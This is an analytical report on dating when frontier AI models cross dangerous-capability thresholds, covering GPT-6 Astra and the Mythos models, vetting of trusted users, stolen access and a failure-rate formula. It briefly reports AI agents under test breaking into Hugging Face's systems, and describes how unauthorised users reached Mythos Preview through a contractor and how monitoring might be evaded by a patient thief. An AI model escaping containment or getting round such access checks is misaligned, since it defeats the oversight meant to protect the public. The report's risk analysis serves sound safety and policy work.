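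3. The threat-actor rule gives the day on which a version that provides the dangerous help first becomes available to the kind of person or group the threshold is about.
4. The general-release rule gives the day on which the public can first use a product built on the underlying model.
5. The expected-harm rule gives the day on which the expected harm from all versions together passes a stated limit.

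Every rule except the expected-harm rule requires evidence that the underlying model has the ability. These rules differ on what else must happen before the date counts.

The best argument for the helpful-only rule is that changes to the filters do not move the date. The rule also fits how Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds. For cyber thresholds, recent events have weakened the objection that a model on the developer's own machines has not yet endangered anyone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable models.

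A more serious problem is that outsiders can rarely observe the date. A model gains abilities gradually during training, and the developer tests it only occasionally. At best, the ability can be dated to between the last test the model failed and the first it passed, and the developer may publish neither result for months. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models' dangers, every three to six months. The report must cover publicly deployed models, but it must cover internal ones only if they pose significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research, so it could omit an internal model with a new biological ability until that model is released. A date under the helpful-only rule should therefore usually be a range.

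The first-outside-user rule is easier to apply because developers tend to announce new access programmes. It also marks a real change, because an ability has effects outside the developer once security companies or laboratories are using it in their work, even if the public has never seen it.

However, the rule can make the date depend on a single unusual user. If Anthropic had exempted one carefully supervised company from its biology classifiers in May 2025, that exemption would have set the date for any biological threshold the model met. Under the equivalence clause, Anthropic was supposed to give such an exemption only if the risk stayed under control. Anyone using the rule must also decide whether outside evaluators count as users.

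Supporters of the threat-actor rule can point out that most biological thresholds specify whom the model would help. A threshold about novices seems to be about what happens when novices have the model, so a date when none of them could use it looks premature. But it is hard to decide when a capability is "available". A public version may refuse a direct request but comply after several days of clever attempts. Anthropic expected that non-experts would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a loophole that it closed the next day might not count as access. Some thresholds also name no threat actor, so the rule gives no date for them.

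A big advantage of using the general release is that almost everyone can agree on its date. The release also matters for thresholds about novices because it gives so many people access to the model. When Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its concern about novices involved large numbers of people with access to unguarded models. The few employees who might steal a model did not greatly affect that risk.

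The version a developer releases to the public usually refuses the dangerous work, so the general-release rule may give an exact date for the arrival of a product that does not provide the ability. The rule also gives no date for a model that the developer never releases, however dangerous it is. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so under this rule the model could not have crossed any threshold.

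In principle, the expected-harm rule accounts for the most factors. A very permissive version used by fifty trusted companies may do less harm than a slightly permissive one used by millions of people, and the rule would count the harm from both. It could also reveal a danger that no single version causes. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction, since it describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models.

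Nobody yet knows how to do the calculation well. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that confident estimates of the expected damage from AI-assisted weapons were not feasible. Anterola and colleagues built a model that adjusts expected harm for how widely a developer releases an AI system, but they chose the cyber values themselves for illustration. They found too little evidence to propose any limit for biology. Even the figure in SB 53 is hard to use in their model, because it applies to a single incident and the model adds up harm over a year.

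Unlike the other rules, the expected-harm rule could also let a model fall back below the threshold, if its developer tightens its filters or software companies fix their most serious flaws. The same model might cross the threshold in April, fall below it in June and cross it again in August. Those dates could accurately reflect changes in the danger, but they would be an odd way to describe the model's ability, which would have stayed the same.

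### The least restricted version depends on the hazard

Often no single version that outsiders can use is the least restricted, so a rule of always dating a crossing from the least restricted version would not avoid the choice. Let A(v) be the set of requests that version v will answer. Version v is less restricted than version w only if A(v) contains everything in A(w) and at least one other request.

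In June 2026 the comparison worked for some pairs of versions. The Mythos 5 that security organisations received answered more than Fable 5, and so would the version Anthropic was planning for biologists. But the security version blocked most biology, and the biology version would block cyber work. Neither answers everything the other does, so neither is less restricted overall, and the versions form only what mathematicians call a partial order.

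OpenAI may have a similar pair. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. A small group of testers also has a version of Astra that can do advanced cyber work.

A helpful-only version, which only the developer and evaluators can use, is the least restricted version of a model because it would answer everything the other versions answer. The helpful-only rule is simple to state partly because it uses this one version for every hazard, while the first-outside-user rule needs a separate version, and often a separate date, for each hazard.

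A claim such as "outsiders first had the unrestricted model in June" is therefore too broad. It should be limited to the hazard the threshold covers, as in "unrestricted for cyber work". A dangerous plan that needed help with both biology and hacking would be even harder to date, because each part might need a different version of the model. An attacker would then need access to both versions, or a partner with access to the one they lacked.

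Even when the hazard is named, versions cannot always be ranked by danger. The version that refuses less may have the weaker underlying model, as is the case with GPT-5.6-Cyber and the public version of Astra. Differences in tools make the comparison harder still. A date for "the least restricted version" is useful only if all the candidates share one underlying model and roughly the same tools.

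### Does it matter who the threshold is about?

OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by the help a model gives novices. According to the definition quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must exceed what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would have provided. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, concerns much the same people.

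Suppose a developer gives a hundred experienced virologists a version with looser biology filters. They may find it very useful, but the version that novices can use has not changed. As long as the virologists don't share their accounts, the looser version does not help a novice make a weapon. The first virologist's approval should therefore not set the date for the novice threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, CB-2, by contrast, concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from the best universities. Many companies that apply for access to biology models would easily fit that description, so vetting may select the very kind of team that the threshold describes. The difference between the approved users and the threat actor should be their intentions.

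The threat-actor rule can therefore give different dates for two biological thresholds on the same model. If Mythos 5.1 had met both CB-1 and CB-2 when the first American laboratories joined Anthropic's programme, their access would have given no date for CB-1, because it would not have put the model in the hands of novices. It would have given a date for CB-2 by September 2026 if "threat actor" refers only to a team's money and skills. If the term also requires bad intentions, there would be no CB-2 date until a malicious team with those resources gained access. Anthropic notes that it has in mind the sort of teams that attackers could realistically assemble, which explains how it chose the level of resources but leaves unclear whether an honest team of the same kind would count.

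A strong objection to this argument is that the thresholds concern a model's ability to help someone, which it can have regardless of who has access to it. A car engine may be powerful enough to drive a car at 250 kilometres an hour even if the manufacturer has fitted every car with a speed limiter. Similarly, a model may be able to turn a novice into a competent weapons maker even if only virologists have access to it.

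The way researchers test models supports this reply. If novices in an uplift trial do much better with a model than without it, the model has the ability, even if no novice outside the trial has ever used it. Researchers use the threat actor in the definition to decide whom to recruit, and a model can meet the definition without anyone of that kind having an account.

The reply is right about the thresholds as Anthropic and OpenAI have worded them, but it leaves out why novices matter. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic explained that the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. That number rises when those people can get the help, not when a model passes a test in a locked-down laboratory.

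The wording therefore favours the helpful-only rule, while the purpose favours the threat-actor rule. It is best to give a separate date for each, because "the model had the ability by September" and "novices could use the ability by September" are different claims, and the second can be false for years after the first becomes true. The first date is usually the one needed to tell when stronger protections were due, and the second is needed to tell when the risk of an attack went up.

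### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra is a fairly clear example because OpenAI named the threshold and published its conclusion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber abilities. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model, with exploit creation blocked for the public.

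The August statement does not give a crossing date under any of the rules, because it describes what OpenAI did not know. Anthropic was in a similar position when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. A company may be unable to rule out a threshold well before its model reaches it, and some such models may never reach it.

The September conclusion is much better evidence, but Astra may have gained the ability before OpenAI announced that conclusion on 1 September. OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations since its earlier assessment. If it tested the same snapshot throughout, Astra already had the ability on 7 August. If it was still training the model, Astra may have gained the ability between the two dates. Under the helpful-only rule, the crossing came by 1 September and possibly before 7 August.

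OpenAI's explanation of the rating fits this rule. The company wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This describes what would happen if someone had both, without implying that any customer did.

Under the first-outside-user rule, the date is about 3 September, because a small group of alpha testers could use Astra for advanced security work when it launched. OpenAI has not named the testers, and some may have started earlier. The date could also be earlier if outside evaluators count as users.

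The threat-actor rule gives no date because OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify who would give the model its goal. The definition covers only what a model can do without human help or with a general goal. A critic could name a threat actor, such as a criminal gang with little technical skill, but the launch still would not establish the date, because the public version refused to create exploits. The critic would have to show that such a gang could get past the safeguards or had obtained the testers' version.

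The general-release date, which falls within a few days of 3 September, is misleading for the Critical threshold because the public version blocked much of the work on which the rating was based. It is still the date most people would remember. A newspaper could accurately report that "a model with Critical cyber abilities went on sale in September", but not that "Critical cyber abilities went on sale".

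The expected-harm rule gives no date, because OpenAI's threshold sets no limit on expected harm. Someone could borrow the billion-dollar figure from SB 53, but would then need to estimate how often people would misuse each version and how much damage they would do.

For Astra, the choice of rule moves the date by about a month at most, unless the ability appeared long before OpenAI's first warning. Even that small a difference can change whether a forecast was correct. For example, a forecast that a model would reach Critical by 31 August might be right under the helpful-only rule but would be wrong under the launch-based rules.

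### The Mythos models and an outside threshold

The Mythos models are harder to date because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, but left the threshold for later. It dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, as Anterola and colleagues note, and did not restore it in version 3.4.

At the June launch, Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It did not tie this to a threshold in its policy, and for cyber risks it could not have. The statement shows that the company had become worried enough to restrict the models, but it can't be used to date a crossing, because nobody can check the models against an undefined threshold.

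A date for Mythos therefore needs a criterion from somewhere else, and the most suitable is probably OpenAI's High threshold for cyber abilities. A model can meet it by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which closely matches what Anthropic says Mythos-class models are good at. Mythos Preview wrote full working exploits in most attempts on one browser test, and Glasswing partners have used Mythos models to find many real flaws. Mythos Preview probably met this criterion, but that is an outsider's judgement, because OpenAI did not rate the model and Anthropic did not use OpenAI's threshold.

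OpenAI's Critical threshold would be a poor choice on this evidence because the Mythos models might have no crossing date under it. The threshold concerns well-defended targets, and neither the browser test nor the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks showed that the models could beat such targets.

Google DeepMind's threshold would raise a different problem. Only selected defenders had Mythos Preview at first, and whether this limited release added "expected harm at severe scale" depends on how safe those organisations were. An evaluator could accept that the model had the ability in April and still conclude that it had not crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. Defining a threshold by harm therefore partly determines how to date the crossing.

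Under the helpful-only rule, a model had crossed OpenAI's High threshold by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before then, so the crossing probably happened earlier.

The first-outside-user rule also gives 7 April, with a small reservation. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview for work on vulnerabilities, but the terms of Project Glasswing do not show exactly which cyber safeguards that version had. A strict reader might instead choose 9 June, when partners could start using Mythos 5, which Anthropic explicitly described as having its cyber safeguards lifted.

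Under the general-release rule, the date depends on which underlying model the claim is about, because the name "Mythos" covers two. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public in any form, so it has no date. The model behind Mythos 5 reached the public on 9 June as Fable 5, with offensive cyber work blocked. Saying only that "Mythos" crossed on 9 June would wrongly include Mythos Preview.

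OpenAI's definition of High, like its definition of Critical, does not specify a threat actor for cyber attacks, so the threat-actor rule gives no date. Even with "ordinary criminals" added to the definition, the rule would give no date based on authorised access, because criminals could openly get only Fable 5. Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview might change that. The expected-harm rule also gives no date, because nobody has both set a harm limit for the Mythos models and estimated the harm from all their versions.

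Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the June launch makes no difference under the rules based on first use or first release, because it doesn't change when either first happened. It could matter a good deal under the expected-harm rule, since a model switched off for customers contributes much less to the total.

### The dates under each rule

| Dating rule | GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI's Critical threshold | Mythos models, by OpenAI's High threshold |
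|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | By 1 September 2026, possibly before 7 August | By 7 April 2026, probably earlier |
| First outside user | About 3 September, counting the alpha testers | 7 April for Mythos Preview; 9 June if the cyber safeguards must be explicitly lifted |
| Threat actor | None, because the definition names no threat actor | None, for the same reason |
| General release | Within days of 3 September, with exploit creation blocked | None for Mythos Preview; 9 June for the model behind Mythos 5, as Fable 5 with cyber work blocked |
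| Expected harm | None, because there is no agreed limit or estimate | None, for the same reason |

The dates for Mythos assume that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both met OpenAI's High threshold. If only the later model did, the earliest known date would move nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June. The two columns also can't show which company was ahead, because Critical is a higher level than High.

A model may have been dangerous even if its entry in the table is "none." Under the threat-actor rule, "none" means that the threshold omits information needed to apply the rule. Under the expected-harm rule, it means that nobody has calculated the expected harm. The only "none" that records something Anthropic did is the general-release entry for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public.

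## How vetting fails and approved accounts are stolen

If the crossing date depends on who can use a model, it matters whether the developer knows who its users are. An applicant may lie, an honest user may later turn dishonest, or someone may steal an account. An access failure occurs whenever someone can use a restricted version they should not have. One reportedly happened with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that selected organisations would receive the model.

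### What developers check

OpenAI checks the identity of individual security researchers through an outside company, Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI rejects anyone found to be under 18.

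When an organisation applies, the developer looks mainly at the institution. Anthropic staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, record and security by hand for the 2025 biology exemptions. For its biology programmes, OpenAI also considers biosafety controls and the planned research. Security teams, in stating their intended use, also claim to have authority over the target. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's programme as serving teams that work on systems they are authorised to protect.

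The developer can keep monitoring users after approving them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that automated monitoring for misuse may cover even customers whose data Anthropic does not retain.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | The applicant is a real person with that name | Whether the person plans misuse or is applying on someone else's behalf |
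| Organisational legitimacy | The institution exists and does relevant work | What each member of staff will do with the access |
| Biosafety and security controls | The institution has rules and people responsible for them | Whether staff follow the rules |
| Stated use | What the applicant has promised to do | Whether later work stays within the promise |
| Continued monitoring | What the account asked the model to do | Why, and who was at the keyboard |

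None of these checks establishes an applicant's intent. They can still reduce misuse, because applicants who have handed over a passport know that investigators could trace a crime back to them. The checks also screen out applicants who cannot produce a convincing institution or project. Those who remain will be better qualified on average, which is reassuring if the main worry is carelessness but much less so if it is a skilled attacker.

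Scientific credentials may be particularly weak evidence of good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported biological misuse of its models, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described the people involved as scientific researchers. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO said more cautiously that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to such weapons, so some of the researchers may not have intended to make one. Whatever they intended, they might well have passed a check of their qualifications.

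### OpenAI's hardware-key rule

An identity check links a person to an account on the day they apply. To make it harder for someone else to use the account later, OpenAI now requires members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device.

The device stores a secret cryptographic key that never leaves it. When the member signs in, OpenAI's website sends a challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. A thief who tricks the member into revealing a password still cannot produce the signature.

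Biometric Update reported that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber would need such a key from 1 September 2026. OpenAI's help article *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak* gives existing members until 1 October, so either OpenAI moved the deadline or the rule began with new members. OpenAI does not accept passkeys (login credentials that replace passwords) saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. The key must also supply proof of its model when the member registers it.

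A member who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot skip the wait or reset the password, which should stop a thief from talking them into handing over the account. However, a careless but honest member may lose the account permanently.

Members lose their approval if they switch off Advanced Account Security, the setting that enforces these rules, or no longer have a qualifying key registered. They can also lose it by changing to a subscription that does not qualify, or through another eligibility or policy decision. Someone who lost access because of their security settings must correct them, verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. They can still use ChatGPT with ordinary safeguards.

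OpenAI's rule covers people who join as individuals. Organisations follow a separate process, and Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts that an enterprise manages. The rule is therefore not evidence of how well a large company secures its logins, though the company may have excellent controls of its own.

The rule also does little to protect software that connects directly to a model. Such software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password, and nobody touches a hardware device when it sends a request. In Daybreak, the relaxed safeguards apply to the project the API key belongs to, so a thief with a copied key might get them too. As an extra protection for GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, which makes a copied key much less useful elsewhere.

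The developer can also make mistakes in its own checks. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue and invited their owners to reapply. Its notice does not explain the fault. OpenAI may have approved people who had not completed the check, or it may only have lost the proof that they had.

### Four ways that access can fail

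The word "misuse" covers several different failures:

1. A malicious applicant gets approval by hiding their purpose or identity.
2. An approved person with honest intentions later turns to misuse.
3. An outsider steals an approved account or key.
4. A supplier with access to the model, such as a contractor that tests it, exposes it to people whom the developer never approved.

Vetting fails when the developer approves someone who applies with malicious intent or becomes malicious later. Theft and exposure through a supplier are account compromises, because they give access to people the developer never approved.

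Each failure needs a different defence. A better identity check can stop an applicant with false papers, but it cannot show that an honest scientist will become bitter five years later. Monitoring or a colleague might catch that scientist. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal but do not stop a staff member who signs in with their own device.

Exposure through suppliers is especially hard to see from outside because the people involved may not appear on any list of approved customers. Developers give models to contractors who rate answers, label data or look for weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such arrangement. Anthropic had overlooked the platforms these contractors use as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. It later corrected its rating of the risk its models had posed that month from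 very low to low.

The 133 million chats matter because people outside the company were using a version without biology filters, which even Anthropic's own assessment had left out. An inventory that lists only products and access programmes would also have omitted it. The 133 million figure is not a count of dangerous requests.

The number of people with access within each customer organisation also matters. David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software-security company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people across the first Glasswing partners probably had Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that a leak "was bound to happen". His figure is a guess, but access for "nearly 50 organisations" may mean access for thousands of employees, which sounds much less safe.

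### Anthropic's assessment of trusted users in 2025

In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic listed seven ways someone might use Claude Opus 4 to develop a biological or similar weapon. It was most concerned about publicly known jailbreaks that worked on nearly any question. Another way was to abuse a trusted-user exemption, either by winning approval or by exploiting an approved customer, for example by stealing its API key.

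Anthropic judged this unlikely. It monitored how exempted customers used the model and required them to meet security standards. It also hired outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked keys, especially those of exempted organisations.

The judgement also depended on Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would need help for weeks or months. If so, a thief who loses access after two days gains little, and the developer has time to notice and respond.

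Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a short session and then spend months carrying it out without AI. The company said it could not be confident about how likely this was, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It still expected its safeguards to help, because the classifiers would try to block even a short exchange and most jailbreaks made the answers worse.

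Those two reassurances are much weaker for a stolen exemption. The exemption is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking answers, and its holder does not need a jailbreak that might make the answers worse. The model's trained refusals would remain, along with any monitoring. The assumption that attackers need weeks of help therefore matters more for trusted accounts than for public ones, though Anthropic applied it to both.

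### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. An unnamed source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg also saw documents.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group found the model using this person's credentials and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The group apparently did not have to defeat the model's safeguards or steal its weights.

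The group reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group described its motive as curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided hacking to escape detection. Both motives could be real. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had the model, but it can't show everything the group did with the model over the previous fortnight.

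At first, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group still had access to Mythos when Bloomberg published its story.

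Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gave more details. According to The Next Web's description, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, for things other than their assigned work. This route had stayed open for several weeks.

This was probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the kind of supplier match. But the press described forum members who used a contractor's credentials and worked out where to find the model, while Anthropic described contractors who obtained a key through a flaw. If these were separate incidents, Mythos Preview had two access failures in its first weeks.

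Anthropic produced the August findings itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi.

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the forum group had the model before CISA, the main US agency for civilian cyber defence. Two other US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reportedly had access by then. For this model, the list of approved users was wrong on the first day, since it omitted people who had the model and did not show outsiders which approved organisations had started using it.

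Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not also have Mythos, and Lindner thought that China already did. The worry is reasonable, because those agencies have far more resources than a group of hobbyists, but it is not evidence that any of them had used the model. A crossing date that depends on a state having access would need more direct evidence.

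### Testing the assessment against the incident

The April incident does not refute Anthropic's 2025 judgement that a weapons maker was unlikely to exploit an exempted biology customer. That judgement was about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. The April incident involved a stronger model that Anthropic had restricted mainly because of its hacking ability, and the users came in through a supplier.

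It does weaken some of the reasons for the judgement. Anthropic had counted on monitoring to reveal trouble, but the discovery it later reported came from an outside tip. A system that searches for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag a request for a simple website, even from someone with no right to use the model. A patient thief could make only harmless requests for weeks and then ask for everything they need in one sitting.

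On the other hand, if the group avoided hacking because it feared detection, the monitoring had some effect. It may have prevented harmful use without preventing access. That would be a benefit, though a smaller one than Anthropic hoped for when it described monitoring as an obstacle to stolen accounts.

Monitoring can also be incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring of stored activity still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That gap concerned Anthropic's own staff, not the forum group, but it suggests that a company that says "we monitor usage" may not see everything.

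The unauthorised access lasted at least two weeks, which reaches the lower end of the time Anthropic thought a weapons maker would need. If someone had misused an exempted biology account for that long, Anthropic's estimate would have provided only limited reassurance.

The assumption does not hold at all for hacking. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning. An attacker with a stolen account might therefore need only one night to get a working exploit, although using it against a real organisation could take longer.

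The 2025 judgement is also harder to apply now because Glasswing has grown, reaching more than 200 companies and governments by June according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Even if each organisation protects its accounts as well as the earlier customers did, a theft from at least one of them becomes more likely as their number rises.

The incident should therefore raise the estimated chance that outsiders get hold of a restricted model, especially through suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about how often those outsiders would want to build a weapon or attack a company. One publicised case is also not enough to estimate a failure rate, because nobody outside the developers knows how many suppliers had access without incident or how many thefts went unnoticed.

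### Evidence from older vetting systems

Institutions were vetting people for access to dangerous materials long before AI, and at least one scientist who passed vetting may later have carried out an attack. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters and had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the conclusion.

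The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) found the genetic evidence consistent with a link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's charge, but not conclusive. The Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not rule on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI had also relied on other kinds of evidence.

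If the FBI was right, a person can pass government checks, work responsibly for years and still carry out an attack. It is less clear which kind of vetting failure this would have been. A panel of behavioural experts concluded in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, so perhaps the army should have refused him from the start.

The comparison with AI is strongest on intent, which no clearance could guarantee in either setting, and weaker on access. Ivins had the pathogen and the skill to handle it, whereas a biologist with a permissive AI model has only advice and must still get the materials. The AI developer can also store every question the biologist asks, while a laboratory cannot record a scientist's thoughts. But developers approve people much faster than governments grant clearances, and they know far less about those people's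 lives.

DNA suppliers face a problem closer to that of the malicious applicant, because they sell something useful to strangers and try to turn away the dangerous ones. They check both the customer and the requested sequence. In 2006, *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had used a fake company name to have a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address.

In a larger test in 2023, researchers from Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. The test does not measure customer checks separately from the screening of sequences. A supplier that fails to recognise a dangerous sequence has no particular reason to investigate the buyer, so some suppliers might have refused had they understood what they were selling.

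The 36 out of 38 result is not a reliable estimate of how often vetting fails in AI programmes, because many DNA orders are cheap and routine, while OpenAI and Anthropic ask for much more before they relax their safeguards. But a developer could use the same method, sending fictitious applicants through its own vetting and counting how many it approves. The published version of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report contains no such count. Anthropic's judgement that malicious applicants are unlikely to succeed therefore has less support than its judgement about jailbreaks, which is based on thousands of hours of testing.

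Criminals already steal AI accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected exposed customer credentials, used them to enter AI services and resold the access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. When stolen access is sold, an attacker can buy it without knowing how to steal an account.

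These cases show that theft is common enough to plan for, but not that criminals regularly obtain the restricted versions. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* explains that the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case with a Fable or Mythos model involved distillation.

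This fits the claim that the people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April did nothing malicious with it. It would also fit if a careful attacker had escaped notice, since a company can report only the misuse it finds. Keys to models with relaxed safeguards are rarer than ordinary keys and their owners should guard them better, but they are also worth more to a thief.

### When honest users are shut out

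Developers can reduce vetting failures by approving fewer people, but most of the people they refuse will probably be honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply and one is malicious. A check that has a 90% chance of catching the malicious applicant and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones would turn away about 50 honest people. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacker could do and what those 50 people would have done with the model.

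Nobody has published error rates for these programmes. The closest available data are on Anthropic's account bans. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. This is not an error rate for trusted access, because the bans cover every kind of violation on ordinary accounts and people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. It does show that a developer makes many decisions about users that it later recognises as mistakes.

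An applicant OpenAI rejects for Daybreak has less chance to get a mistake corrected. The verification process sometimes offers another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule the result or explain which checks led to it, so an honest researcher may never learn why they failed. Honest researchers may also fail because of where they live, since OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Axios reported that organisations also spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the June launch. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker fallback model. A security team without connections could therefore miss the restricted version and also get less help from the public one.

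Monitoring may deter some users who would pass the checks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that Anthropic's mandatory data retention for safety monitoring could also expose their data to government access. A company with trade secrets might decline a more capable model for that reason alone.

Approval does not always lead to use, either. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Nine stated who was eligible, but for eight or nine of the ten, depending on the coder, the public terms did not show that a researcher could go straight from an award to the intended work. The coding relied partly on judgement, and the two model-assisted passes often disagreed on this point.

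Lavinda also followed her own case. She had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, and her university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after she reported asking for permission, she had received only an automatic receipt. This was one request at one university, for a workspace rather than relaxed safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how long other laboratories wait.

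Still, a laboratory approved to use a restricted biology model could face a similar delay, since the university's rules would apply there too. The developer might then count the laboratory as having access weeks before anyone in it had used the model, while a person with a stolen key would not have to wait for a committee's approval.

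## Calculating how access failures move the date

Under the threat-actor rule, a version restricted to approved users does not set a crossing date until an access failure lets a threat actor use it. Nobody can predict when that will happen, but a simple formula can turn estimates about vetting and theft into a probability for each possible date.

### From accounts to a yearly rate

The formula needs six numbers. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real programme.

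| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Approved accounts | 2,000 |
| c | Yearly compromise rate per account | 0.5% |
| w | Share of compromises that reach a threat actor | 1% |
| m | Malicious applicants a year | 2 |
| v | Share of malicious applicants the developer approves | 5% |
| u | Share of failures that last long enough to help | 20% |

The expected number of useful failures a year is

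R = (n·c·w + m·v)·u.

In the example, outsiders compromise 2,000 × 0.5% = 10 accounts a year. One in a hundred of these reaches a threat actor, or 0.1 a year. The developer also approves 2 × 5% = 0.1 malicious applicants a year, which brings the total to 0.2 failures a year. A fifth of these last long enough to help a threat actor, so R is 0.04, or one useful failure every 25 years on average.

If failures happen independently and at a steady rate of R per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is exp(−R·t). The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − exp(−R·t), and the median wait for the first failure is ln 2 / R, or about 17 years.

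The possible dates are spread very widely around that median. There is a 10% chance of a useful failure within 2.6 years and a 10% chance that none will have happened after 57 years. For a claim about a single model, a better measure is the chance of a useful failure while that model is on offer, which here is about 4% for one year. If the claim is about an ability that later models share, the waiting time continues when the developer replaces the model.

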